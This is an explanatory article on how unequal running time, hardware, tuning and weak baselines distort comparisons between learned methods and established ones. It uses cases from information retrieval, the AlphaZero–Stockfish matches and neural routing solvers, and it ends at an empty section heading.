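# How unequal compute budgets distort claims that learned methods beat established baselines

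## What must be equal when a trained model is compared with an older method

Machine-learning researchers usually argue for a new method by running it and an existing method on the same test problems and claiming an advance if the new method's results are better. The strength of that claim depends on the computing resources each method had, because almost any program does better with a minute on a fast machine than with a second on a slow one. If the methods had different running times, hardware or preparation, a reader cannot tell how much of the difference in results comes from the methods themselves.

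The new method in these tables is a *learned method*, whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data or experience. It is usually a neural network, which has many adjustable weights that training changes gradually until the network's outputs on example problems are good. The *baseline* is the existing method that researchers compare the new method with. Some baselines are earlier neural networks, but many are programs that people wrote by hand around a mathematical idea.

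One example of a routing problem is finding the shortest route for a delivery van that must visit 100 addresses and return to its depot. The number of possible orders has 158 digits, so no program can try them all. A *solver* is a program that searches for a good or optimal solution to each instance of such a problem separately. An instance here is one list of addresses. An exact solver runs until it has proved that no shorter route exists. A *heuristic* is a solver that looks for good solutions quickly, without proving that they are optimal. It might start from any route and keep rearranging stretches of it as long as the route gets shorter. A learned method trains on many example instances beforehand, then produces a route for a new list of addresses almost at once.

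The usual measure of quality is the *gap*, which tells how far a solution's cost lies above the best known cost, in per cent:

gap = 100 × (cost of the solution − best known cost) / best known cost

If the best route anyone has found is 200 km long, a route of 203 km has a gap of 1.5%.

### What a method can spend

A method's *budget* is all the resources it may use, of which running time is only the most visible. Even running time needs a definition. In *Designing and Reporting on Computational Experiments with Heuristic Methods*, Barr, Golden and colleagues (1995) ask researchers to include all preprocessing, such as calculating the distances between addresses, and to report both when the heuristic found its best solution and when the run ended. These two times can differ greatly. Many heuristics keep searching until somebody stops them, so the "running time" of a baseline in a table may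 just be the time limit its users chose.

Running times are also hard to compare across different hardware. Researchers often run a heuristic on a single CPU core and a neural network on a GPU, a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units that can work on many instances at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a GPU finishes 1,000 instances in 500 seconds, which a results table would list as 0.5 seconds per instance. A heuristic that needs 1 second per instance on one core looks half as fast, but a server with 16 cores can run 16 copies of it at once and finish all 1,000 instances in about 63 seconds. No pairing of chips is uniquely fair. Seconds on different machines are not a common unit, but the methods can be compared by purchase price, rental cost or electricity use.

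The number of attempts is also part of the budget. Many methods involve chance and give a different answer on each run, so the best of 100 runs will generally beat a single run of the same program. With language models, asking for many independent answers and choosing one by a vote or a check is called *repeated sampling*. Barr and colleagues' rule for random methods is that the time reported for a solution should include all the runs, even the unsuccessful ones.

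Both methods also need equal tuning before the test. *Tuning* means trying settings of a method and keeping the best. The number of settings tried can decide a comparison, as later disputes over new models and optimizers show. Barr and colleagues want an estimate of the time spent on tuning, because a heuristic that took a week or two to devise may need another month or two of adjustment.

A learned method must be trained before it solves its first real instance, whereas a hand-written heuristic needs no training. Whether this one-time difference matters depends on how many instances follow. If training takes C seconds and the learned method then saves s seconds on each instance, it recovers the training time after C / s instances. With a hypothetical 100 hours of training and a hypothetical saving of 1 second per instance, that is 360,000 instances. A courier firm that solves 1,000 a day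 would get there in about a year, but a planner with 50 instances never would. If the problems change and the network needs retraining, the count starts again.

The baseline often benefits from more engineering effort. Hooker (1995) pointed out in *Testing Heuristics* that a new idea in its first rough implementation has to compete with commercial solvers that may reflect decades of work on details such as memory use. Interior-point methods, for example, became a serious rival to the long-established simplex method for problems with linear constraints. But Hooker cites three specialists who suggested that if these methods had appeared a couple of years later, after a spurt of improvement in simplex programs, researchers might have judged them too unpromising to pursue.

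A *weak baseline* is one that is slower, older or worse configured than the best available. A *compute-matched comparison* gives the methods the same stated budget, or compares them at the same quality.

### Equal time and equal quality

A heuristic that keeps improving its solution has a *quality-time curve*, which shows the solution quality it has reached at each moment of its run. Barr and colleagues recommend a graph of this curve as perhaps the most illuminating way to display a heuristic's performance. A table with one time and one gap per method shows only one point on each curve, and the choice of point can change which method looks better. The numbers below are invented.

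| Method | Running time | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.1 s | 2% |
| Baseline | 1 s | 1% |
| Baseline | 60 s | 0.1% |
| Learned method | 0.5 s | 1.5% |

The baseline passed the learned method's quality within the first second and took the rest of the minute to reach 0.1%, which the learned method did not reach. A paper that quotes only the last two rows can still claim that the learned method is "120 times faster", since 60 / 0.5 = 120.

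A comparison at equal time needs the baseline's gap at 0.5 s. The sensible course is to run the baseline for half a second and look. Without the program, a reader can interpolate. Heuristics tend to improve quickly at first and then more and more slowly, so it is better to draw the straight line against the logarithm of time than against time itself. Between 0.1 s and 1 s the time grows tenfold while the gap falls by one percentage point, which gives

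gap(t) ≈ 2 − log₁₀(t / 0.1)

with t in seconds. At 0.5 s the logarithm is about 0.7 and the gap about 1.3%, which is better than the learned method's 1.5%. For equal quality, set the gap to 1.5% and solve for the time: t = 0.1 × √10, or about 0.32 s. The baseline needs 0.32 s for what takes the learned method 0.5 s. The method that was "120 times faster" is about 1.6 times slower.

For a single point like this one, comparing at equal time and at equal quality always gives the same winner. A heuristic keeps the best solution it has found, so its gap never rises, and if the gap is below 1.5% at 0.5 s, it must have passed 1.5% earlier. But the lead can look larger or smaller depending on the measure. Here the baseline leads by 0.2 percentage points, or a factor of 1.6 in time. Between 1 s and 60 s, where the invented curve is flatter, the same 0.2 points would correspond to a factor of about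 2.5. If the learned method also has a curve, for instance because it can sample more routes in more time, the two curves may cross. The better method then depends on how long the user is willing to wait.

A learned method can also remain better after matching. Suppose it had reached 1% in its half second. The baseline needs one second to reach 1%, so the learned method is better at equal time and at equal quality. It is 2 times faster, but the careless comparison with the 60-second run would still have made it look 120 times faster. Critics of learned fluid simulators later asked for comparisons at equal accuracy or equal running time.

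Barr and colleagues also summarise the shape of the curve with a ratio, the time a heuristic takes to come within 5% of its best solution's value divided by the time it takes to find that best solution. The invented baseline is within 2% after 0.1 s. If it found its best solution at 60 s, its ratio is below 0.002, and it spent nearly the whole minute on the last 2% of improvement. A comparison that counts the full minute as the baseline's run time therefore includes time spent reaching a precision that the trained model never reached.

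### What operations research already asked for

Researchers in operations research, the field that applies mathematics to planning, scheduling and routing, argued about such tests long before neural networks were included in them. Barr and colleagues recommend comparing a new heuristic with the best competing method. They say researchers should obtain the rival program, or write one, and run it in the same computing environment rather than copy published figures from other machines and problems. Where no rival exists, they suggest an easy control, which is to run a simple local search repeatedly from random starting points and show that the new heuristic does significantly better.

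They also say that an author who tries different settings on an instance and reports the best solution should give either the average time over all the settings or both the standard and the hand-tuned times. Authors should also justify the rule for stopping a run, because it would be easy to make long runs first and invent a convenient rule afterwards, which they call "unethical". The 60-second limit in the invented table would be such a rule if the author had picked it after seeing the curve.

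Hooker, writing in the same year, complained that most experiments on heuristics resemble "track meets", and doubted that running these contests better would help much. Differences between machines are the smallest problem, since researchers can use identical machines or correct for their speed. Coding skill, tuning and effort are far harder to equalise. Hooker saw no answer in sight to how far authors may adjust their own program to the test problems, whether they must adjust the rival program as well, or how much adjustment of one is equivalent to how much of the other. Default settings do not settle these questions, because somebody has to choose them, and no developer will choose defaults that do badly on the current benchmarks.

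He proposed controlled experiments instead. One of his examples concerns programs that decide whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. These programs fix one variable at a time as true or false, and a "branching rule" picks the next variable. The study he describes varied only the rule and tested two explanations of why some rules work better. The experiments refuted the idea that good rules steer towards the subproblems most likely to have a solution, but were consistent with the idea that good rules simplify the remaining problem as much as possible. By the usual standards, the study contributed nothing because faster programs already existed.

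Hooker's advice to count the steps of a search instead of the seconds works well for understanding algorithms, and it makes hardware irrelevant. It works less well for comparing a neural network with a hand-written heuristic, because the two have no step in common to count. The comparison then has to use time, money or energy. A claim that one method beats another also requires a fair race, which Barr and colleagues' rules are meant to ensure.

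### The same complaint in machine learning

A well-documented case comes from research on search engines. In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, Lin (2018) examined two recent papers, without naming them, on neural ranking models, which order documents by relevance to a query. Both papers reported results on Robust04, a collection of news documents with about 250 search topics and human judgments of which documents are relevant. The main score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as relevant documents move up the list. Lin's baseline combined two old techniques, BM25 and RM3. BM25 scores a document by the query words it contains. RM3 then adds words from the top results to the query and searches again.

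In one paper, the best neural model scored 0.2971 and the paper's own version of query expansion scored 0.2865. After careful tuning on the same data splits, the old combination scored 0.2973. The neural model still scored slightly higher on another measure, the share of relevant documents among the first 20 (0.3948 against 0.3871). In the other paper, the best score was 0.272, and the only baselines were two variants of BM25, at 0.238 and 0.250. The tuned combination reached 0.2991. The main experiments in that paper used a different collection, as Lin acknowledged, and its aim was to improve on earlier neural models, which it did.

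The earlier comparisons were unequal mainly in tuning. Lin's generous grid for the three RM3 settings contains 50 × 50 × 11 = 27,500 combinations, and he compared the result with scores copied from the neural papers. His result shows that the published margins were not evidence that the neural models were better than the old method. It is weaker evidence of how well those models would have done with a comparable search over their own settings.

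Lin did not claim that two papers represented the field. A few months later, Yang, Lu and colleagues, including Lin, collected the scores of 109 papers that had used Robust04 since 2005 in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019). In 36 of these papers, the baseline scored below the median entry in the original 2004 competition. This problem was not limited to neural papers, but it was more common among them (8 of 18) than among the others (28 of 91). In 65 of the 109 papers, even the best result was below that of RM3 with default settings. The highest score in any of the papers dated from 2009.

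Yang and colleagues also tested five neural models from a public toolkit, using each to reorder the strong baseline's results. Only one produced a statistically significant gain, from 0.3033 to 0.3152. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the other four might have done better in their inventors' own implementations. All five models also had only the collection's modest number of human judgments to learn from.

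In *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), written for a December 2019 journal issue, Lin publicly took back his "heretical beliefs" after a single year. By then, researchers had begun using transformers, a type of neural network, pretrained on large amounts of text before they learned to rank. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2020) credited them with a paradigm shift. Lin's change of mind does not validate the two earlier papers, whose margins had depended on badly tuned baselines. It does show that a weak baseline reveals little about the prospects of a line of research, since Lin had been right about the earlier evidence and still had to revise his view within a year.

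In *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), Liao, Taori and colleagues drew on 107 papers about evaluation practice in computer vision, language processing, recommender systems and other fields, and sorted the failures they found into two classes. Failures of *internal validity* make the measurement on a single benchmark unreliable. Failures of *external validity* occur when progress on the benchmark does not carry over to other data or to the real task, for example because the data contain a shortcut. One group of X-ray classifiers had learned to recognise collapsed lungs by the chest drains that doctors insert to treat them.

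Unequal budgets are a problem of internal validity. Liao and colleagues identify four kinds of internal validity failure: differing implementations of the same method, errors in the test set, overfitting through repeated use of the same test set, and inadequate baselines. Differing implementations can change results greatly. Among three versions of one reinforcement-learning algorithm, the best scored nearly 2,000 on a simulated running task, while another scored 500. Most studies that looked for overfitting to popular test sets found little of it, although it is a common worry. Inadequate baselines appeared in many fields. Well-tuned matrix factorization, an older technique for predicting users' ratings, outperformed newer recommender systems, and slightly modified random search outperformed many deep reinforcement-learning algorithms on simulated control tasks. The 107 papers Liao and colleagues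 reviewed are mostly critiques, so they indicate which failures recur but not how many machine-learning papers suffer from them.

### Why honest authors produce unequal comparisons

Neither Hooker nor Lin accuses anyone of cheating, and the mismatch can arise without it. Researchers know their own method best, having worked on it for months, and when it scores badly they suspect a bug or a poor setting and look for it. They don't look for such problems when the baseline scores badly, because that is the result they expected. Lin suspects this sort of confirmation bias, and notes that careful tuning of the baseline can only reduce the "amount of winning".

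Some researchers pick a weak baseline without knowing it, by downloading a poor implementation of a published method. Published descriptions leave out dozens of small decisions, such as how to split text into words, so implementations of the same method can perform differently. Lin cites a comparison of four systems, all presented as implementations of BM25, that differed substantially in effectiveness.

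Hooker observed that researchers submit their work if a new algorithm wins its comparison and write it off if the algorithm loses. So even if every laboratory tested carefully, chance and small inequalities would favour some new methods and hurt others, and readers would mostly see the favoured ones. Selective publication can also hurt new methods. Test problems typically enter circulation in papers whose algorithms did well on them, so a new method with different strengths starts at a disadvantage on the accepted problems.

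Lin describes the result as a collective action problem. A researcher who insists on the strongest baseline publishes less for the same effort, while colleagues who do not insist lose nothing. He therefore had little hope that urging researchers to use stronger baselines would work, and proposed that conference chairs rule out simple word-matching models as competitive baselines and have reviewers check. He also wanted a public leaderboard that runs submitted programs on hidden test data. Such a leaderboard could give every program the same machine and time limit, but it would not equalize the tuning and training done beforehand.

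## AlphaZero against Stockfish: a claim retested under other conditions

In December 2017, DeepMind, Alphabet's artificial intelligence company, announced that its program AlphaZero had taught itself chess within hours and then beaten Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. Within days, chess players and programmers disputed the conditions of the match. A year later, DeepMind published results from a much longer match that addressed most of the complaints.

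Stockfish at that time scored each position with a handwritten formula that added up features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. It applied the formula to tens of millions of positions per second in an *alpha-beta search*, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. AlphaZero used a large neural network that gave a probability for each move in a position and an estimate of the game's outcome. Its *Monte Carlo tree search* followed the lines that the network rated as promising and averaged the network's outcome estimates along them. The network learned only from games AlphaZero played against itself.

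### The match of December 2017

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero and Stockfish 8 one minute per move for 100 games. Stockfish ran on 64 threads (streams of instructions that a processor handles in parallel) with a 1 GB hash table, which stores results for positions it has already examined. AlphaZero ran on a single machine with four TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

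With half a point for a draw, that is a score of 64%. Chess players convert such scores into a difference in Elo rating:

D = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

where p is the score as a fraction. For p = 0.64, the difference is about 100 points.

The preprint also includes a less famous test, in which Silver and colleagues played 100 games from each of twelve popular human openings. AlphaZero won 290 of these 1,200 games, drew 886 and lost 24, for a score of 61%, or an advantage of about 78 Elo points. It was still clearly ahead, but its unbeaten record depended on where the games started.

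### What the critics objected to

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, sent Chess.com a long comment, which Doggers published in *AlphaZero Chess*. Most of it concerned how DeepMind had configured Stockfish rather than how much computing power Stockfish had.

His main complaint was the fixed minute per move. Stockfish's developers had worked hard to make it recognise critical moments and spend extra time on them, which a fixed time per move prevents. Both programs had the same total time, but only Stockfish lost a feature it normally relies on. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) went further, describing AlphaZero as optimised for minute-by-minute play. The preprint does not support this, since AlphaZero spent only about 40 milliseconds on each move during training.

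Romstad also considered the hash table far too small for 64 threads. Stockfish's threads share results through this table, and when it fills up, they lose results they may need again. Memory is part of a compute budget, but such a machine could easily have provided a few more gigabytes, so the small table was closer to a bad setting than to a shortage of resources. The number of threads was also a problem, because nobody had tested Stockfish much with so many.

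Stockfish 8 was a year old, which made it a weak baseline in the sense of the previous section, though probably not a very weak one. Other critics complained that Stockfish had no opening book, a stored collection of good first moves, and no endgame tablebases, which list the perfect move in every position with only a few pieces left. The blog Chess for All Ages (2018) checked this against the preprint, where Silver and colleagues describe both as parts of a typical chess program but mention neither among the match settings.

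The objections about compute came mainly from others. Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura told Chess.com that AlphaZero was "basically using the Google super computer" while Stockfish ran on something like his laptop. He was wrong about the match, in which AlphaZero used four chips and Stockfish ran on far more threads than a laptop has. His description fits the training better, since 5,000 TPUs spent nine hours generating games for AlphaZero to learn from, which would have taken a single TPU about five years. For this reason, Romstad called the widely repeated "4 hours of learning" highly misleading.

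AlphaZero's training matters a great deal to a claim about which method produces a strong program with fewer resources, but not to a claim about which finished program plays better. Developing Stockfish also took years of programming, as well as test games on volunteers' computers, and neither of DeepMind's papers estimates the total labor and compute.

Jose Camacho Collados, an AI researcher and chess master quoted in The Register, objected to the playing hardware as well, pointing out that engines in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) compete on the same processor. He also criticised DeepMind's choice of sample games, because all ten it published were AlphaZero wins. This second criticism concerned how DeepMind reported the match, and the full score was not in dispute.

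Romstad expected that AlphaZero, too, would play better with more work, but he thought a match under normal conditions would have produced many more draws.

### The longer match of 2018

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, December 2018) reports the new match. Each program now had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and could divide this time freely among its moves. Matthew Lai, a co-author, wrote in the forum thread *Alphazero news* (2018) that these were the time limits of the TCEC final that Stockfish won in 2016. The Chess Programming Wiki's *AlphaZero* page lists Stockfish's other settings, which followed the same final.

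| | 2017 match | 2018 main match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game + 15 s per move |
| Stockfish version | 8 | 8 |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 threads on 44 cores |
| Hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Endgame tablebases | none mentioned | up to six pieces |
| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 cores |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
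| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.5% |

The new time limits let Stockfish take full advantage of its time management, whereas AlphaZero used a twentieth of its remaining time on each move. AlphaZero still won nearly 26 games for each one it lost.

But AlphaZero's lead was roughly half that of 2017, as a score of 57.5% corresponds to about 52 Elo points. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop. If the games are independent, the 95% range for the lead is about 68 to 134 points in the first match and 44 to 60 in the second. Romstad had also been right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%.

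The two matches differ in too many ways to attribute half of the original lead to bad settings, or to say how much each objection mattered. Strong programs draw more often when they have more time, and draws pull any score towards 50%. DeepMind had also retrained AlphaZero.

The main match did not settle the complaint about the old version, so Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaZero against the newest development version of Stockfish, from 13 January 2018, and against a variant with a strong opening book. AlphaZero won both matches by a large margin. In *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, Pete (2018) noted that the book did help Stockfish, which now won a substantial number of games with the white pieces. This may be partly because AlphaZero had to vary its opening moves at random to avoid repeating the same game, and lost some games as a result.

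DeepMind did not release AlphaZero. Lai argued that releasing it would take a lot of work and that the ideas mattered more than the implementation, which the team had described in detail. Outsiders therefore still could not choose the match conditions or test AlphaZero against Stockfish 10, which was available by the time the paper came out.

### A tenth of the time

The strongest evidence on the hardware question comes from games in which Stockfish kept its full time and AlphaZero had a fraction of it. AlphaZero still won the match with a tenth of the time (18 minutes against three hours, not counting added seconds). According to Pete, Stockfish first outscored AlphaZero when the ratio reached 30 to 1, so AlphaZero's advantage disappeared somewhere between 10 to 1 and 30 to 1.

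Giving a program a tenth of the time has much the same effect as running it on a machine ten times slower. AlphaZero would therefore still have won after a correction for any hardware advantage of up to tenfold. A critic who thinks four TPUs were an unfair match for 44 cores must argue that the advantage was larger than that.

This factor applies only to Stockfish 8 and to very long games. Chess programs improve slowly after hours of searching, so the weaker program needs much more time to make up even a small difference in strength. In one-minute games, the same programs might have broken even at a quite different time ratio.

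### Why cores and tensor chips have no exchange rate

The time-odds games avoid the hardware problem without solving it. Alpha-beta search is a long chain of varied steps in which each decision depends on the last, which suits a CPU core. A TPU or GPU multiplies large blocks of numbers at once, which is most of the work in running a large neural network. Stockfish cannot use TPUs or GPUs, and AlphaZero would be very slow on CPU cores alone, so running both on the same hardware would be unfair to one of them. Silver and colleagues ran each program on the hardware it was designed for. They likened a first-generation TPU to a Titan V, a commercially available graphics card, in how fast it runs a network, but added that the two are "not directly comparable".

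Counting operations does not solve the problem either. In the forum thread *For a chess engine, which gives more Elo per dollar?*, someone compared the engines by their number of multiplications. The chess programmer H. G. Muller replied that one could just as well count branches, the points at which a program decides what to do next. He wrote that Stockfish would be no match for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's methods, if both executed the same number of branches per second. Without an objective reason for choosing the measure, he added, "you can make the comparison come out any way you want". The same problem arises in routing, where researchers compare networks on GPUs with solvers on processor cores.

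Chess enthusiasts needed some rule for their own matches, so they made one up. The forum thread *Interessanter Blog-Artikel* describes the "Leela ratio":

Leela ratio = 875 × (Leela's positions per second) / (Stockfish's positions per second)

The number 875 comes from the search speeds in the 2017 match, in which Stockfish searched 70 million positions per second and AlphaZero 80,000. A ratio of 1 therefore reproduces the balance of that match, and a higher ratio means that the GPU side has the stronger hardware. This measure treats the 2017 match as fair, although people disputed its fairness.

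The rule also depends on how speed is measured. The 2018 paper gives 60 million and 60,000 positions per second, which makes the ratio 0.875 and would suggest that AlphaZero's relative hardware had become weaker. But Lai explained that the team had measured speed differently. He believed the earlier figures came from the starting position alone, while the later ones covered all moves of the games.

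Other testers compensate for unequal hardware by adjusting thinking time. SP-CC's *Lc0 or other GPU-Neural Nets versus Stockfish 15.1 testing* gave Stockfish half of Leela's thinking time because its processor was faster relative to its graphics card than on TCEC's machines. This imitates TCEC's balance between the two engines, which is itself a choice.

Positions per second is a good way to compare two machines running the same program. It is less useful for comparing different programs because it doesn't measure how much work goes into judging each position or how well the search chooses which positions to judge. AlphaZero examined a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish and won, because it judged each one more carefully and wasted fewer on bad moves. An even clearer example came in 2020, when Stockfish became stronger after it began searching only about half as many positions per second,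 according to the Chess Programming Wiki.

### Stockfish's own neural network

By then Leela had caught up with Stockfish. *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship* (2020) reports its win in the tournament's final. In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a neural network of their own, described in *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*. NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network", a technique from shogi (Japanese chess). The network is small, and a typical move changes only a few of its inputs, so the program can update part of the calculation instead of starting again. This makes it fast enough to run on ordinary processors. The developers trained it on the evaluations of millions of positions and kept Stockfish's alpha-beta search.

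They then played the new evaluation against the handwritten one on the same kind of processor with the same time. The network gained about 93 Elo points in 60,000 fast games on one thread each, and about 89 in 40,000 somewhat slower games on eight threads. Compute was matched except for training, and the test was close to the controlled experiment that Hooker had asked for because only the evaluation changed. AlphaZero had changed the evaluation, the search and the hardware together, so readers could not tell from its victory how much the learned evaluation contributed.

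The Stockfish team made the network the default in version 12, and expected that version to win at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against version 11. For version 14, they worked with the Leela team on a better network. In August 2023 they deleted the handwritten evaluation, which was by then about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to project documentation reproduced in the forum thread *SF wiki exploration*.

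A match between Stockfish and Leela therefore no longer tests a handwritten method against a learned one. Both engines evaluate positions with networks, but they differ in network size, search and chips. Silver and colleagues wrote in 2018 that AlphaZero's results called into question the belief that alpha-beta search is inherently superior in chess. Since then, alpha-beta search with a small network has done better in TCEC, where the organisers fix the hardware for each side. Stockfish beat Leela in six consecutive finals from 2022 to 2025, and the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026) lists Leela's scores as between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100.

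Stockfish won its twelfth TCEC title in a row in the season that ended in April 2026, beating a newcomer called Reckless 59 to 41 (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*). Leela missed the final but had scored 50% against Stockfish in a small number of games in the division below it. Leela has also won shorter events, including one in which it finished a point ahead of Stockfish 17 (Chessdom, *Leela Chess Zero wins TCEC Swiss 7*).

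The argument about hardware has continued, but the question is now whether the conditions are unfair to Leela rather than to Stockfish. Since 2025, TCEC has let Stockfish use up to 512 threads, while Leela gets a server with eight RTX 5090 graphics cards. In *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, Rebel (2026), a member of a chess programming forum, asked whether this was fair. Another member compared giving Leela so much GPU power to "tying a rocket to a horse".

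## Neural networks against routing solvers

Tests of neural networks on routing problems raise the same hardware question as AlphaZero's matches, because the network runs on a GPU and the established solver runs on CPU cores. Comparison is easier than in chess, because researchers can measure the length of a route and record each solver's quality-time curve instead of playing two programs against each other. Early papers usually reported only one or two times and gaps per method, and the choice of those points often favoured the networks.

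### The problems and the solvers

The *travelling salesman problem* (TSP) asks for the shortest round trip that visits every city on a list exactly once. The *capacitated vehicle routing problem* (CVRP) adds a depot and vehicles with limited space. Customer i has a demand qᵢ, and each vehicle can carry at most Q. A valid solution is a set of routes that start and end at the depot and together visit every customer exactly once. On each route, the demands must satisfy

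Σ qᵢ ≤ Q

The goal is to minimize total distance. In nearly all the experiments below, cities and customers are points on a flat map, and distances are measured in straight lines.

LKH-3, by Keld Helsgaun, starts from a complete tour and repeatedly replaces a few connections with others that shorten it. It stays fast by trying only a small set of promising connections. For vehicle routing, it converts the problem into a TSP and adds penalties for overloaded vehicles. Hybrid genetic search (HGS), by Thibaut Vidal and colleagues, keeps a population of solutions, combines two of them into a new one and improves it with small rearrangements. Neural route builders add one stop at a time, and many follow the Attention Model, which Kool, van Hoof and Welling introduced in *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!* (2018). Its encoder turns each customer's position and demand into a list of numbers,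 which its decoder uses to give each remaining customer a probability of being the next stop. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable customer and yields one solution. *Sampling* draws customers at random according to the probabilities, builds many solutions and keeps the shortest.

### How the published tables favoured the networks

Kool and colleagues timed each method on 10,000 random instances. With 100 cities or customers, they obtained these results:

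| Method | TSP gap | TSP time | CVRP gap | CVRP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concorde (exact solver) | 0% | 3 min | – | – |
| LKH-3 | 0% | 21 min | 0% | 13 h |
| OR-Tools | 2.90% | not given | 9.67% | not given |
| Attention Model, greedy | 4.53% | 6 s | 7.34% | 8 s |
| Attention Model, 1,280 samples | 2.26% | 1 h | 3.72% | 2 h |

The times cover all 10,000 instances, on one GPU for the network and on 32 processor threads for the solvers. On the CVRP, greedy decoding looks almost 6,000 times as fast as LKH-3. But the network's solutions had a gap of 7.34%, and the reported times don't show how soon LKH-3 got below that gap. Kool and colleagues knew that most methods can trade time for quality, but they considered full trade-off curves impractical.

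Concorde took 3 minutes to find the shortest tour for all 10,000 TSP instances and prove each one optimal. The network sampled for an hour, and its tours were still 2.26% longer than the optimum. It was faster than Concorde only with greedy decoding, which increased the gap to 4.53%.

Other papers often gave the solver a single thread while a GPU worked on thousands of instances at once. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) did this in *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Heavy Decoder* when they tested their network, LEHD, and they warned readers not to compare the two sets of times directly. On 128 instances with 500 cities, the exact solver Concorde took 32 minutes on one processor, while LEHD's greedy decoding took 0.3 minutes with an optimality gap of 1.56%. Running 16 copies of Concorde on 16 cores would cut its time to about 2 minutes, if the copies did not slow each other down. LEHD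 would then be about 7 times as fast as Concorde instead of about 100 times.

Thyssens, Falkner and colleagues (2023), in *Routing Arena*, object that the total time for a test set mainly measures how well a program handles many instances in parallel. Total time is still the right measure for a firm that has 10,000 instances waiting at once, but a planner with a single instance gains nothing from batching and needs to know how long that instance takes.

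Thyssens and colleagues also point out that users often give solvers a very high number of iterations in advance, although the solver may find its final solution to a simple instance within milliseconds. A table then lists the whole run as the solver's time. Readers can also misjudge the networks by combining the speed of one setting with the accuracy of another. LEHD's published gap of 0.72% on instances with 1,000 cities comes from a long run in which it built a tour and then rebuilt random stretches of it 1,000 times. This took 7 hours for 128 instances, whereas Concorde needed 7.8 hours on one processor to find and prove the optimal tours. LEHD's greedy decoding took 1.6 minutes but had a gap of 3.17%.

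The choice of baseline also helped the networks. Many machine-learning papers treated OR-Tools, Google's free, general-purpose optimisation toolkit, as one of the best routing solvers. In *RP-DQN* (2021), Bdeir, Boeder and colleagues used it as their only classical baseline for vehicle routing with several depots. OR-Tools' routes were 12% to 26% longer than their network's best. They chose OR-Tools for its flexibility, but it had no ready-made solver for this problem, so they imitated several depots by giving vehicles different start and end points. Vidal and colleagues had already published a hybrid genetic algorithm for the problem in 2012.

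LKH-3 can also be a weak baseline. Luo and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, LEHD was the first purely learned method to outperform LKH-3 on CVRP instances with 200 and 500 customers. Its solutions were 0.38% and 0.35% shorter than LKH-3's. In the same experiment, HGS's solutions were 1.13% and 1.79% shorter than LKH-3's, although HGS ran for longer than LEHD.

### Guidelines from operations research and tests at equal time

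Accorsi, Lodi and Vigo (2021) address these problems in *Guidelines for the Computational Testing of Machine Learning approaches*. They ask researchers to use benchmark instances familiar to the routing community, include the best available solver for each problem, and compare averages over a reasonable number of runs, typically 10 or 50. Like Barr and colleagues, they want a plot of the gap against time. For exact solvers, they also want researchers to report when the solver found its final solution, because the solver may spend most of its run proving that no better one exists.

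They also say most machine-learning papers are wrong to count OR-Tools among the best open-source solvers. Their evidence comes from Vidal's tests on the X instances, a standard set of 100 CVRP instances with 100 to 1,000 customers. Each solver had the same time on the same kind of machine. SISR is a heuristic that repeatedly removes strings of neighbouring customers and reinserts them.

| Solver | Mean gap | Gap with 1,000 customers |
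|---|---|---|
| HGS | 0.11% | 0.54% |
| SISR | 0.19% | 0.24% |
| OR-Tools | 4.01% | 7.91% |

If a network found routes 3% shorter than those of OR-Tools on these instances, its gap would still be about 0.9%, eight times that of HGS. Beating OR-Tools is therefore weak evidence that a network is competitive.

Accorsi and colleagues recommend reporting times for a single thread on an ordinary CPU. This suits most routing solvers, but it takes away the hardware that neural networks need, much as running AlphaZero on CPU cores would have done. They also accept alternatives, such as reporting how much the GPU speeds up the network, or roughly how many CPU cores would match it. *Deep Policy Dynamic Programming for Vehicle Routing Problems* (2021) takes a similar approach and compares one GPU with 16 CPUs. That ratio is a choice, but readers who prefer another can convert the times themselves.

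Thyssens and colleagues tried to correct for hardware with public benchmark scores. If a machine has score s and the reference machine has score s₀, the method's time limit T becomes

T′ = T × s₀ / s

so a faster machine gets less time. They needed separate reference machines for GPU and CPU methods, and admit that this is not ideal. Within each group the formula works well, but it doesn't settle how much processor time equals a second on a GPU.

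The tests covered 19 sets of CVRP instances and allowed 2.4 seconds per customer in most of them. Most of the networks were also retrained on similar instances. HGS had an average gap of 0.004%, against 0.58% for LKH-3 and 3.62% for POMO, a successor of the Attention Model, followed by a conventional search. No plausible correction of the exchange rate would reverse HGS's lead. Extra time would not have helped most methods much, because their curves were nearly flat. The better group of methods already had gaps below 2% after a twentieth of the time limit.

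The networks' one good result was on uniformly random instances with 100 customers, where a learned method called SGBS+EAS reached a gap of 0.22%, compared with 1.14% for LKH-3. HGS was far ahead of both at 0.006%. A paper with LKH-3 as its strongest baseline could have accurately reported that the learned method clearly beat it.

### Where the networks keep an advantage

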